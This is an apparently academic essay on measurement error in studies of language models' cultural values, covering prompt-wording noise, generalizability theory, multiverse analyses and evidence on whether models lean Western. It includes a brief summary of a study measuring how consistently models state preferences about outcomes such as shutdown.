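Wording is important in the invented example, but it isn't always. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the sources of variance in a safety test where language models act as judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the final score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7%. Wang found that on tests of ability, when researchers compare models question by question, the random variation in a model's answers is typically a larger source of error than the choice of questions, which makes more repeats worthwhile.

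Survey answers from models are probably more sensitive to wording, given the effects of option order, labels and roles. The size of this sensitivity should not be assumed, but a pilot study can measure it. Researchers give several models a few items in a few wordings, repeat each combination, and fit a statistical model that estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends this kind of modeling for AI evaluations in general. For the main study, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than on the number of answers.

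Leaving out a source of variance does more harm as a study grows. Messing had models judge 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 100 pairs, the intervals contained the target value about 95% of the time. With 2,000 pairs, they contained it only 78% of the time. The extra data narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and prompt, which differed slightly from the target value. The same would happen to a researcher who asked two models thousands of value questions in a single wording.

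### A test of twelve models

Researchers who measure the values of language models rarely report whether repeating a measurement gives similar results. Didenko and colleagues examined 14 instruments for measuring these values and found a repeatability statistic for only three. One of these statistics is the noise-to-signal ratio, from an August 2026 study.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models the ten items of the cultural map: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They opened the prompt in 30 ways, writing each of ten phrasings of the respondent's identity, like those Tao and colleagues used, in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. A friendly opening might include "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", while a combative one told the model to answer "directly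 and decisively".

For each model *m* and item *q* they calculated

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of ten repeats with one wording, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across the 30 wordings, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. When Gemma2-2B rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, its answers varied by 1.62 between repeats and 1.52 between wordings. The models' averages varied by 1.90, so the ratio is 1.65. Nguyen and Ahmad treat any ratio above 1 as a failure.

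Three of the 120 pairs of model and item had no ratio because of refusals. Of the other 117 pairs, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1, including 14 above 2. The median was 0.87. The highest was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, on the item about whether abortion is justifiable. Large commercial models could also be unstable. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten items, while GPT-4o-mini failed on only two.

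The balance between the two kinds of noise also differed between models. For Yi-6B, a Chinese open-weight model, answers varied more across repeats than across wordings on all ten items. For Claude, all the measured noise came from wording, but only because Nguyen and Ahmad ran it at settings meant to remove randomness, explaining that its interface has no way to fix the random seed. They could have measured the noise between repeats without fixing the seed, by asking the same question several times at the normal temperature.

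Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the cultural map, the largest shift of any model. Nguyen and Ahmad describe this shift as comparable to the distances between countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. Each position is already an average over ten phrasings, so averaging over phrasings that share a tone evidently doesn't remove its effect. Some of the shift was common to the models, with the combative tone moving them an average of 0.51 units toward the secular end of the map. A shared shift distorts comparisons with countries more than comparisons between models.

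### What does a ratio above 1 mean?

The ratio describes a single answer to a single wording, as Nguyen and Ahmad say when they define it, so the 42% figure does not mean that 42% of these measurements are worthless. Averaging over many wordings greatly reduces the noise. If the 30 wordings were independent, averaging would divide the noise by $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5. Applying this correction to the published figures, with the actual number of valid answers for each pair, leaves only two of the 117 pairs with a ratio above 1. Both belong to AceGPT-7B, which refused often.

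Dividing by 5.5 overstates how much averaging reduces the noise, because the 30 wordings are variations on three tones and so aren't independent. If they reduced the noise only as much as three independent wordings would, about 23 pairs would stay above 1. The real number is probably between 2 and 23, so averaging helps a lot but may well leave some items too noisy to use.

The way the ratio combines the two kinds of noise also raises it. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, so the usual method is to add the squares of their standard deviations and take the square root. Nguyen and Ahmad add the standard deviations directly and call the result a conservative upper bound. This avoids overstating how reliable the models are, but it makes failures more common. With the usual method, about 37 pairs have a ratio above 1 instead of 49.

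For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the sum may count the same noise twice. Nguyen and Ahmad write in one passage that they queried commercial models at the default temperature throughout, but in another they give a temperature of zero for the test of 30 wordings. If the first description is correct, the answers to different wordings already differ partly by chance, and adding $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ counts that chance variation again. Leaving out $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ would reduce GPT-4o's failures from six to one and GPT-4o-mini's from two to none, so GPT-4o's poor result may be due more to the calculation than to the model.

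The denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal, also includes differences between the models' average answers that have nothing to do with culture. A small model that misunderstands the scale increases the "signal" and so lowers every model's ratio. Conversely, if all 12 models gave nearly the same answers as Danes, the signal would be close to zero and the ratios would be enormous, even though the models clearly resembled Danes. A high ratio is a reason to doubt claims about how particular models differ from one another, but it is much weaker evidence against a claim that models in general lean one way. The models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map did all lean one way, falling in its self-expressive half.

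A low ratio can mislead too. Claude's ratio for whether homosexuality is justifiable was 0.57, well below the threshold, yet 25 of the 29 other wordings produced a different rating from the first wording, counting even a change from 9 to 8. The ratio is low because the models disagreed so widely on this item that Claude's variation is small by comparison.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding items with a ratio above 1 from claims about culture. This would remove a median of four of the ten items per model and, like dropping refusals, would often remove the question about abortion. Dropping different items for different models would also mean comparing the models on different questions. It seems better to keep the items, use more varied wordings, and report the standard error of the average.

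Despite these problems, the study shows that one answer to one wording of a question is often too noisy to distinguish a model from the others. This matters because sampling one answer per question was the most common method in the earlier publications Libovický lists.

### How much depends on the type of question?

Rewording a prompt is a fairly small change. A larger one is to measure the same preference with a different kind of question, such as a rating instead of a choice. Researchers can check whether the result holds across such changes with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests. They divide the variance in a set of scores between what is being measured and the conditions of measurement, then predict how well the result would hold up under new conditions.

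Brennan explains it with a hypothetical writing exam. The variance between people's underlying writing scores is 0.25. Different people also do better on different essay topics (0.15), and some graders favor some people (0.04). The remaining variance is 0.12. With three topics and two graders, the error that affects people's relative standing is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6, or 0.09. The generalizability coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74, so about 74% of the variance in the exam's scores would reappear with new topics and new graders.

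*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, August 2026) applied the theory to language models. It studied how models would prefer to be treated, rather than culture. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, losing memory between conversations, and being free to leave a distressing conversation. Hung asked eight models about these outcomes using five instruments, or types of question, with five repeats.

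Hung wanted to know whether a model would rank the 15 outcomes similarly across five instruments. In the first, the model chose between two described situations, and in the second, it predicted its own choice. In the next two, the model could earn points by taking an option with a drawback, which grew in numbered or verbal steps until the model stopped taking it. In the last, the model stated directly how much of one outcome was worth a given amount of another.

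A model's ranking mostly did not hold across instruments. The part that was specific to the model and held across instruments had a variance of 0.0279, while the part that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.1963, or 87.6% of the two combined. Some instrument dependence would appear by chance in any data of this size, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which the instrument had no effect. In those simulations, the instrument-dependent share averaged 27.8%, with a maximum of 44.2%.

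Repeats added a further variance of 0.3279. For *i* instruments and *r* repeats, the generalizability coefficient is

$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{i} + \dfrac{0.3279}{ir}}$$

With one instrument and one repeat, the coefficient is 0.051, so only about a twentieth of the variance in such a study would reappear with a new instrument and a new repeat. Ten repeats raise the coefficient to 0.109, but no number of repeats could raise it above 0.124, because repeats don't reduce the error from the choice of instrument. Hung's design, with five instruments and five repeats, reaches 0.348. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each.

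Didenko and colleagues cite a similar pattern in work by Žatuchin, where the coefficient rose only from 0.347 to 0.365 when the number of repeats increased from 1 to 20.

These averages hide large differences between outcomes, so an instrument that is unreliable on average can still measure a particular outcome reliably. Analyzed on its own, the models' attitude to human oversight had a coefficient of 0.894 with five instruments and five repeats. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of its memory, the coefficient was zero.

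### How far does Hung's result carry over?

Hung's percentages may not hold for cultural surveys. Models may have learned much steadier answers about religion or family, which people have written about for centuries, than about having their own weights deleted. They may also have learned fixed responses to questions about shutdown, in which case their answers on cultural topics could be the less steady ones. Nobody has yet run the same 15 cultural items through five different instruments, so the size of the effect for cultural values is unknown.

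Hung also had to drop three of the eight models because the method requires a score in every cell and these models had missing answers. The three were Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, which is built on Llama. Claude gave usable answers to 63.3% of the questions and refused 18.4%, while Hermes gave usable answers to 37.1%. The 87.6% figure therefore covers only the five models that gave usable answers to almost every question.

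Those five also ranked the outcomes similarly, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95 among their average rankings. When models are this similar, even a moderate instrument effect will be large relative to the variance between them. Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio has the same weakness. Claude's ranking correlated less with the other models' rankings (−0.14 to 0.54), so a study that managed to include it might have found a larger stable difference.

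The estimate of 38 instruments assumes that new instruments are a random draw from the same population as the first five, but those five were not equally different from one another. Choosing between two situations and predicting that choice gave almost identical rankings (a correlation of 0.99), and the two instruments with rising costs correlated at 0.86. There was little or no agreement between these two pairs, and two correlations were negative. Adding 33 close copies of the existing instruments would therefore help very little, while a few well-designed new ones might help more than the formula predicts.

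Both negative correlations involved the instrument with verbal steps, and Hung could not completely rule out having scored it backwards. Such an error could not explain the main result by itself, because removing any one of the five instruments left the instrument-dependent share between 81.3% and 93.4%.

Because the instruments use different units, Hung also put the scores from each model and instrument on a common scale before the analysis. This removed any overall difference in level between models. The study can therefore show that a model's ranking of outcomes depends on the instrument, but not whether one model scores higher than another overall, which is what many cultural comparisons report.

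## What happens when every defensible version of a study is run?

More wordings and more items make an average more precise, but researchers still have to decide how to extract the answers, what to do about refusals and how to measure distance. The standard error from a single study doesn't account for these decisions. Researchers can account for them with a multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible combination and report all the results. Sara Steegen, Gelman and two colleagues introduced the term in 2016, when they reanalyzed a study linking women's fertility to their political attitudes. They used between 120 and 210 combinations, and some later analyses have used billions.

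### From a claim to a grid

A multiverse analysis needs a claim precise enough for each specification to support or contradict. One such claim about culture is that, when models are asked in English with no country named, Chinese models' answers are further from Americans' answers than Western models' answers are. Each specification produces one number, the average distance of the Chinese models from Americans minus the average distance of the Western models. A positive number supports the claim.

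Suppose a study uses the ten questions behind the cultural map. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them as happiness, trust, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, post-materialism and an index of personal autonomy. The next step is to list the choices that researchers could reasonably make differently.

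| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the prompt | "Average human being", "typical person", or none | 3 |
| Order of the answer options | Original or reversed | 2 |
| Reasoning | Answer only, or reasons first | 2 |
| Extracting the answer | Most likely answer, 100 random samples, or probabilities of the first piece of text | 3 |
| Distance measure | Distance on the map, mean squared difference, or Jensen–Shannon distance | 3 |
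| Refusals | Drop the item or ask again | 2 |

Multiplying these gives 216 combinations, of which 138 remain after removing those that make no sense or duplicate others. If the model writes its reasons first, the first piece of text isn't an answer, so its probabilities are useless (36 combinations). The Jensen–Shannon distance compares whole distributions, so it is unsuitable when only the most likely answer is recorded (24 combinations). A model can't refuse when researchers only read the probabilities of the answer letters, so the two rules for refusals give identical results (18 duplicates).

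Other researchers could defend a different number. Someone who thinks the most likely answer is always a bad summary of a model would drop another 48 combinations and keep 90. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, point out that deciding what goes into a multiverse is itself a researcher degree of freedom. They recommend preregistering the combinations, and running only a small set of the most important ones if the full grid would take too many resources. They also recommend reporting combinations that fail to produce a result, which published papers usually leave out.

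### Drawing the curve and finding what drives it

Libovický reports distances between four small models and Americans, which are enough for a very small multiverse analysis. Qwen comes from a Chinese developer and the other three models from Western ones. The table lists Qwen's distance minus the average distance of the Western models, in sorted order.

| Specification | Qwen | Western average | Difference |
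|---|---|---|---|
| Number only, greedy | 0.082 | 0.119 | −0.037 |
| Reasons first, sampled | 0.062 | 0.069 | −0.007 |
| Number only, sampled | 0.074 | 0.058 | 0.016 |
| Reasons first, greedy | 0.199 | 0.135 | 0.064 |

The last column is a specification curve with four points. Two support the claim that the Chinese model is further from Americans, and two contradict it. In a full-size curve, researchers plot hundreds of such points from smallest to largest, with rows of marks underneath showing which analysis options produced each one. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) draws these curves for published papers and divides every result by the published estimate. A point at 1 therefore matches the published estimate, and a point below 0 has the opposite sign.

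To find which choice drives the spread, researchers often calculate eta-squared, the share of the variance in the results that goes with one choice:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_j n_j(\bar{x}_j-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the result of one specification, $\bar{x}$ is the average of all results, and $\bar{x}_j$ is the average of the $n_j$ specifications that use option *j*. For the four results above, asking for reasons accounts for 28% of the variance, the decoding method for 1%, and the interaction between them for the other 71%. Asking for reasons raises the difference by 0.101 with greedy decoding but lowers it by 0.023 with sampling. A researcher who tested only one decoding method would therefore have been misled about the effect of asking for reasons with the other.

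The total spread can be misleading because some variation is legitimate. Answers should change when the prompt describes a different persona. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, separates this variation from the rest with an "artifact share". This is the variation explained by parts of the prompt that shouldn't matter, divided by the variation explained by those parts and the persona combined. If the irrelevant parts explain 20% of the variation and the persona another 20%, the artifact share is 50%.

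### Testing the whole curve

The 138 specifications in the example all use the same models and questions, so they are not independent tests. If the Chinese models are unusual for a reason unrelated to China, most of the estimates on the curve will shift in the same direction. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, who developed specification curve analysis, therefore test the curve as a whole.

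Researchers pick a summary of the curve, such as the median result. They shuffle the labels, here by randomly deciding which models count as Chinese, so that any remaining difference is due to chance. They repeat the shuffle many times, recalculating every specification each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled curves with a summary at least as extreme as that of the real curve.

This test can't give a significant result with Libovický's four models. There are only four ways to choose which one is labelled Chinese, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. With five Chinese and five Western models, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.004. Adding specifications doesn't lower this minimum, so it can't make up for having too few models.

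The test also shows why agreement between specifications can be weak evidence. If all 138 specifications always gave nearly the same estimate, they would agree on its sign after every shuffle too, and in about half of the shuffles every estimate would be positive. The size of the effect would then be much more informative than the number of specifications that agree.

### Simulated people, 252 ways

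Several researchers have run grids like this with language models, though not to study a model's own values. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) examined silicon samples, sets of model-generated answers meant to stand in for human ones.

The human data came from 85 people who had completed two scales. One measures the belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings about African Americans and European Americans. Cummins had nine models predict each person's answers. The 252 specifications differed in the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much the prompt revealed about the person (nothing, age and gender, or a detailed profile), and whether the model answered everything at once, one scale at a time, or one item at a time.

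Among the humans, the two scales correlated at 0.26. In the silicon samples, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest specification, at 0.24, used GPT-3.5 with a temperature of 1 and a detailed profile. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00.

The human correlation is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 85 people and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. Cummins repeatedly split these people into random halves and found that the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24. The silicon samples had a median error of 0.26. By this test, a typical specification predicted the correlation about as well as a survey of 42 people would, though 42 people are too few to measure it well.

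The small sample is a much less convincing explanation for the differences between specifications, since every specification simulated the same 85 people. Random variation in the models' answers doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because even the 31 usable specifications with a temperature of zero covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78.

Researchers can't reliably avoid these differences between specifications by choosing the one that best fits a sample. Cummins chose the specification that best matched one half of the people, and its error was only 0.003 in that half but 0.381 in the other. With so many specifications, one will nearly always match a small sample by luck.

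The best specification also depended on the goal. Specifications that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale tended to have slightly larger errors in the correlation between the two scales.

### A published result, 66 ways

Cummins then applied the method to a well-known study. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate respondents to the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. They gave the model all but one of a person's answers and asked it to predict the missing one. They then measured how strongly each pair of variables, such as church attendance and vote choice, was associated in the human data and in the simulated data. The two sets of associations correlated at 0.72.

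Cummins repeated the procedure with 500 of the respondents and 66 specifications, which combined four newer models, several temperature or reasoning settings, three prompt styles and two amounts of information about each respondent. Thirteen specifications didn't produce enough usable answers, because models refused to predict people's gender, age or race. In the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

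The top of this range is less reliable than the bottom. Some specifications had complete predictions for very few people, in one case only six. Among those with complete predictions for at least 100 people, the highest correlation was 0.78, so the 0.84 must come from fewer than 100. The low results are harder to dismiss. When Cummins left out gender, age and race, all 66 specifications produced a result, and the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

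These results don't show that Argyle and colleagues picked a lucky specification, since none of the 66 used GPT-3. The original study also did better than all 53 specifications on another measure, the average error in the strength of the associations (0.05, compared with 0.08 to 0.19). But a reader of the original paper who expected a correlation of about 0.72 from a different model or prompt could be badly wrong.

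### A difference that keeps its direction

Some results hold across different versions of a study. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh had six models answer three questions from the 2024 ANES as supporters of one party or the other. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the register of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), the temperature and the number of example answers. This gave 2,592 possible combinations, and they ran 600 of them.

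The gap between simulated partisans went in the same direction in 95% of specifications for two questions and in 83% for the third. The threshold from shuffled data was about 49%, so the agreement is far greater than expected by chance (p < 0.0001). These percentages describe the whole grid only if the 600 specifications are representative of it, but a result this strong would probably hold despite some imbalance.

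The size of the gap was much less accurate. On the well-posed questions, the simulated partisans were 1.71 to 2.17 times as far apart as real ones. A researcher could safely use these models to predict which party favors a policy more, but would overestimate how much the parties disagree.

The choice that mattered most also depended on the topic. On gun control, the framing of the question had the largest eta-squared, at 0.160, and the model was second, at 0.065. On the other two questions, the model mattered most. Even on gun control, the six choices taken separately explain at most about 49% of the variance, because the five besides framing each have an eta-squared of 0.065 or less. The rest must come from combinations of choices and from noise, which also accounted for most of the variance in the small example with Qwen.

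Partisan differences may have held up better than Cummins's correlation because they are larger. American parties disagree strongly and publicly about issues like gun control, while a correlation of 0.26 can easily disappear when a study is run differently. If size is the reason, the largest cultural differences, such as those on religion, are more likely to keep their direction than the smaller ones, but no one has tested this.

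### Positive, absent and reversed anchoring

The widest range of conclusions comes from Vaccaro's experiment on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls estimates toward it. The 2,430 specifications combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index Vaccaro used, 0 means no anchoring and human results usually fall between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

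Vaccaro warns of an "illusion of robustness". With this many results to choose from, a researcher could pick three models from different companies and truthfully report that all three show human-like anchoring.

The experiment is an illustration, as Vaccaro says, and it doesn't settle whether language models are prone to anchoring. It probably also exaggerates how much complete studies would differ, because each specification used only one question. Most researchers would average over several, which would remove some of the extreme results.

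### Are all the specifications equally good?

Critics of multiverse analysis object that it treats good and bad specifications alike. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most common result is the most likely to be true. But how common a result is depends partly on how the researcher built the grid of specifications.

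The 138-cell grid has this problem. Random samples account for 72 of its cells, or 52%, mainly because all three distance measures work with them. Suppose the claim about Chinese models holds in all of these cells and no others. Adding a fourth distance measure that also works only with samples would raise support for the claim from 52% to 59% of cells, although nothing about the models would have changed.

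One answer is to remove the weaker specifications. In the small example with Qwen, greedy decoding is the weaker method because it discards the variation in a model's answers. Removing it shrinks the difference between the highest and lowest results from 0.101 to 0.023, but the two remaining results still have opposite signs.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested this answer on a larger scale. They had AI agents analyze three datasets a total of 4,946 times, and used another AI system to reject analyses with serious errors, such as invented results. The 3,303 analyses that passed still differed widely. On one dataset, about television news and political views, even the direction of the effect varied. The researchers caused some of this variation deliberately, by telling two of their five types of agent to look for results that supported the hypothesis.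 Screening out bad specifications is worthwhile, but researchers can't rely on it to produce agreement.

### Do all the specifications ask the same question?

A more serious problem is that some choices change what a study measures. Statisticians call the quantity a study tries to estimate its estimand. If two specifications have different estimands, there is no reason to expect the same answer from both.

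Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind in political science. Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas ran a very large number of analyses and concluded that results in their field vary greatly with the choice of statistical model. Katrin Auspurg replied that many of those models were unjustified once the researcher settled on a clear estimand, and that these models had produced much of the variation.

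Vaccaro's grid is open to the same criticism. In some specifications the model had to compare its estimate with the anchor, while in others the anchor was incidental. A model could easily be influenced by only the first kind of anchor, which would be a finding about anchoring rather than a sign that the results are unreliable. For the same reason, the grid about Chinese models leaves out Chinese-language prompts. They would test whether language affects a model's answers, which needs its own multiverse.

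Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance, and their analyses still disagreed. So a vague question can't fully explain the spread in results, though it may explain much of it in other studies.

Which versions belong in a multiverse also depends on its purpose. Researchers who want to know how far Chinese models are from American opinion should keep the estimand fixed. But if they want to criticize a body of research that uses "Western values" for several different measurements, they can fairly include all of those measurements. The spread of results then shows how much the conclusion depends on a definition that the papers left vague.

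### Can a large grid bury a real effect?

Suppose a third of the specifications measure something well and give an effect of 0.30, while the rest measure it badly and give an effect of zero. The median of the whole curve is then zero. Someone who wanted to dismiss a finding could add poor specifications until the median fell to zero.

Two teams of psychologists ran specification curve analyses on the same three datasets of adolescents and reached different conclusions. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski studied technology use and well-being, and concluded that any association was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues used a different set of specifications, looking specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. The method alone couldn't settle which team was right.

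Researchers can guard against this by plotting the results separately for each option. An effect that appears in every well-measured specification and in none of the others will then be obvious, even if the overall median is zero. Preregistering the grid helps too.

Findings don't always disappear when many specifications are run. Linde and colleagues reanalyzed a study that found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. All 144 of their specifications gave a positive estimate, although some uncertainty intervals included zero. Readers can therefore be more confident about the direction of the effect than they could be from the original result alone.

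Rohrer and colleagues recommend multiverse analysis mainly as a way to think about and criticize research, and advise against taking it too seriously as a way to reach conclusions. This seems right for studies of language models. A specification curve that crosses zero is a good reason to doubt a general claim, but one that doesn't is only as convincing as its specifications, which could all share the same flaw.

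### The missing multiverse of cultural values

Nobody appears to have published a full multiverse analysis of a claim about language models that relies on the World Values Survey or Hofstede's questionnaire. Khan and colleagues come closest. They tested several choices and called for systematic robustness checks, but they reported the effect of each choice separately instead of a curve of the results from all combinations.

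Other researchers have run some of the possible combinations of design choices. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to six models in two languages, with an American persona, a Chinese persona or none, which makes 36 conditions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* covers ten models and 63 items from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, with and without a cultural perspective in the prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* covers four models, 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, 13 pairings of language and country, and four kinds of prompt, one of which names no country. Multiplied together, these give 21,008 combinations, the same as the number of responses analyzed, so the study can't also have varied the order of the options or the decoding method.

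These studies mostly vary what interests their authors, such as language and persona. A multiverse analysis would also vary choices that shouldn't matter, because those choices can make an artifact look like a finding.

Collecting enough answers is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Many of the 138 specifications in the example reuse the same answers, so researchers would need only about 12,180 answers per model, plus any repeats after refusals. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* used 17,280 responses for its 36 conditions. Researchers can also generate the variations with existing software such as *QSTN* (2025), a Python framework that its developers tested on more than 40 million responses.

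## Do language models lean toward Western values?

The best-known claim about language models' values is that they are Western. Several teams have tested this claim with different questions, models and scoring methods, and their combined results cover some of the specifications that a full multiverse analysis would include.

### How the claim began

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, treated GPT as another country in the World Values Survey. They collected 1,000 answers from GPT to each question and compared it with 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

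Atari and colleagues measured how closely GPT's answers tracked each country's average answers. Their main result is that, across the 49 countries with the necessary data, this similarity fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States rose, with a correlation of −0.70. Similarity also correlated with human development and with income per person, both at 0.85. So "GPT resembles people in rich countries" fits the data at least as well as "GPT resembles Americans". Atari and colleagues call the pattern WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), which covers both descriptions.

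The other founding study, by Tao and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, September 2024), used only the ten questions behind the cultural map but covered five GPT models released between 2020 and 2024. GPT-4o was nearest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands (0.21), GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden (0.24) and GPT-4 to Australia (0.86). These four models were all furthest from Jordan, at distances of 4.10 to 5.14. Tao and colleagues concluded that the models resemble English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

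All five models leaned toward self-expression values. Their results were much less consistent on the axis from traditional to secular values, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average.

### How ten answers become a point

Tao and colleagues calculated the self-expression coordinate as

$$x = 1.81\sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j\,\frac{r_j-\mu_j}{s_j} + 0.38$$

where $r_j$ is the answer to question *j*, $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human answers, and $w_j$ is the question's weight on this axis. The secular coordinate uses a second set of weights, with 1.61 and −0.01 in place of 1.81 and 0.38. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. Tao and colleagues put each model through the formula as if it were a single respondent, once per wording, and averaged the results.

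This treats a model differently from a country. A country's score is an average over people who disagree, so it is rarely extreme. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, GPT-4o consistently answers 10 out of 10, but a country could average 10 only if every respondent chose 10. A model that gives the self-expressive answer to every question will therefore score as more self-expressive than any country, even though many individual Swedes might score as high as the model.

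### Ten models on the map, and two that refused

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise in English with 12 models and a map built from 88 countries. The table shows where the models fell on that map with the neutral wordings.

| Model | Developer's country | Self-expression | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
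| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |

Nguyen and Ahmad built this map from national averages, so the average country scores 0.38 on the self-expression axis and −0.01 on the secular axis. All ten models score higher than that on self-expression, though Gemma2-2B only slightly. On the secular axis, six models score above the average country and four below. The models' mean secular score is 0.59, with a standard error of about 0.65, so these data don't show a secular lean.

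The other two models have no position because the formula requires answers to all ten questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings. AceGPT-7B, the model built for Arabic, refused to answer the question about national pride. The refused questions are again contested ones, so the excluded models are not a random subset.

AceGPT's refusal also depended on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, it gave no usable answer about national pride in any of the 30 wordings, but with random sampling it gave a usable answer in five of ten runs. A study that used sampling might have been able to place it. As an illustration only, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the missing answer with a neutral value, which put AceGPT at about 0.5 on the self-expression axis and 1.5 on the secular one. That self-expression score is close to the average country's,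 so the unanimous result could partly reflect which models were left out.

### What does "Western" mean beyond the last country?

Two of the Qwen models appear to be more secular than any of the 88 countries. They are at 3.77 and 3.96 on the secular axis, and Nguyen and Ahmad's plot of the countries ends at 2.6. GPT-4o-mini may well be beyond every country on the other axis, since it is 2.39 units further out than the next model, but Nguyen and Ahmad don't list the countries' coordinates.

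A model can still be very different from its nearest country, and Atari and colleagues found signs of this with their much longer list of questions. GPT looked Western on the two components that captured the most variation between countries (34.3% together). On the third and fourth components, which a two-dimensional map leaves out, GPT was an outlier among human populations.

Western countries also differ in where they fall on the map. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the United States as more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies, yet strongly self-expressive. Western countries mainly share an emphasis on self-expression, which includes tolerance, trust, personal autonomy and political participation. GPT-4o-mini is more traditional than the average country and Qwen2.5-3B is apparently more secular than any country, so calling both "Western" is only informative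 if it means that they lean toward self-expression.

### Newer models and other kinds of question

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a larger and more recent model, Gemma-4-31B. When the model was asked to answer as a "typical human", its answers placed it among the Catholic European countries rather than the English-speaking and Protestant ones.

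Giving advice is closer to what people use these models for. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts signaled one of ten countries by naming it, using its language, or both. The exception was the American baseline, which was in English and named no country. Two other AI models rated the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted from each country's ratings a benchmark based on the World Values Survey.

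On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark, with the largest gap for Nigeria (1.85). The advice was less individualist than the benchmark for Japan (−0.43) and for a dilemma about challenging a manager (−0.26).

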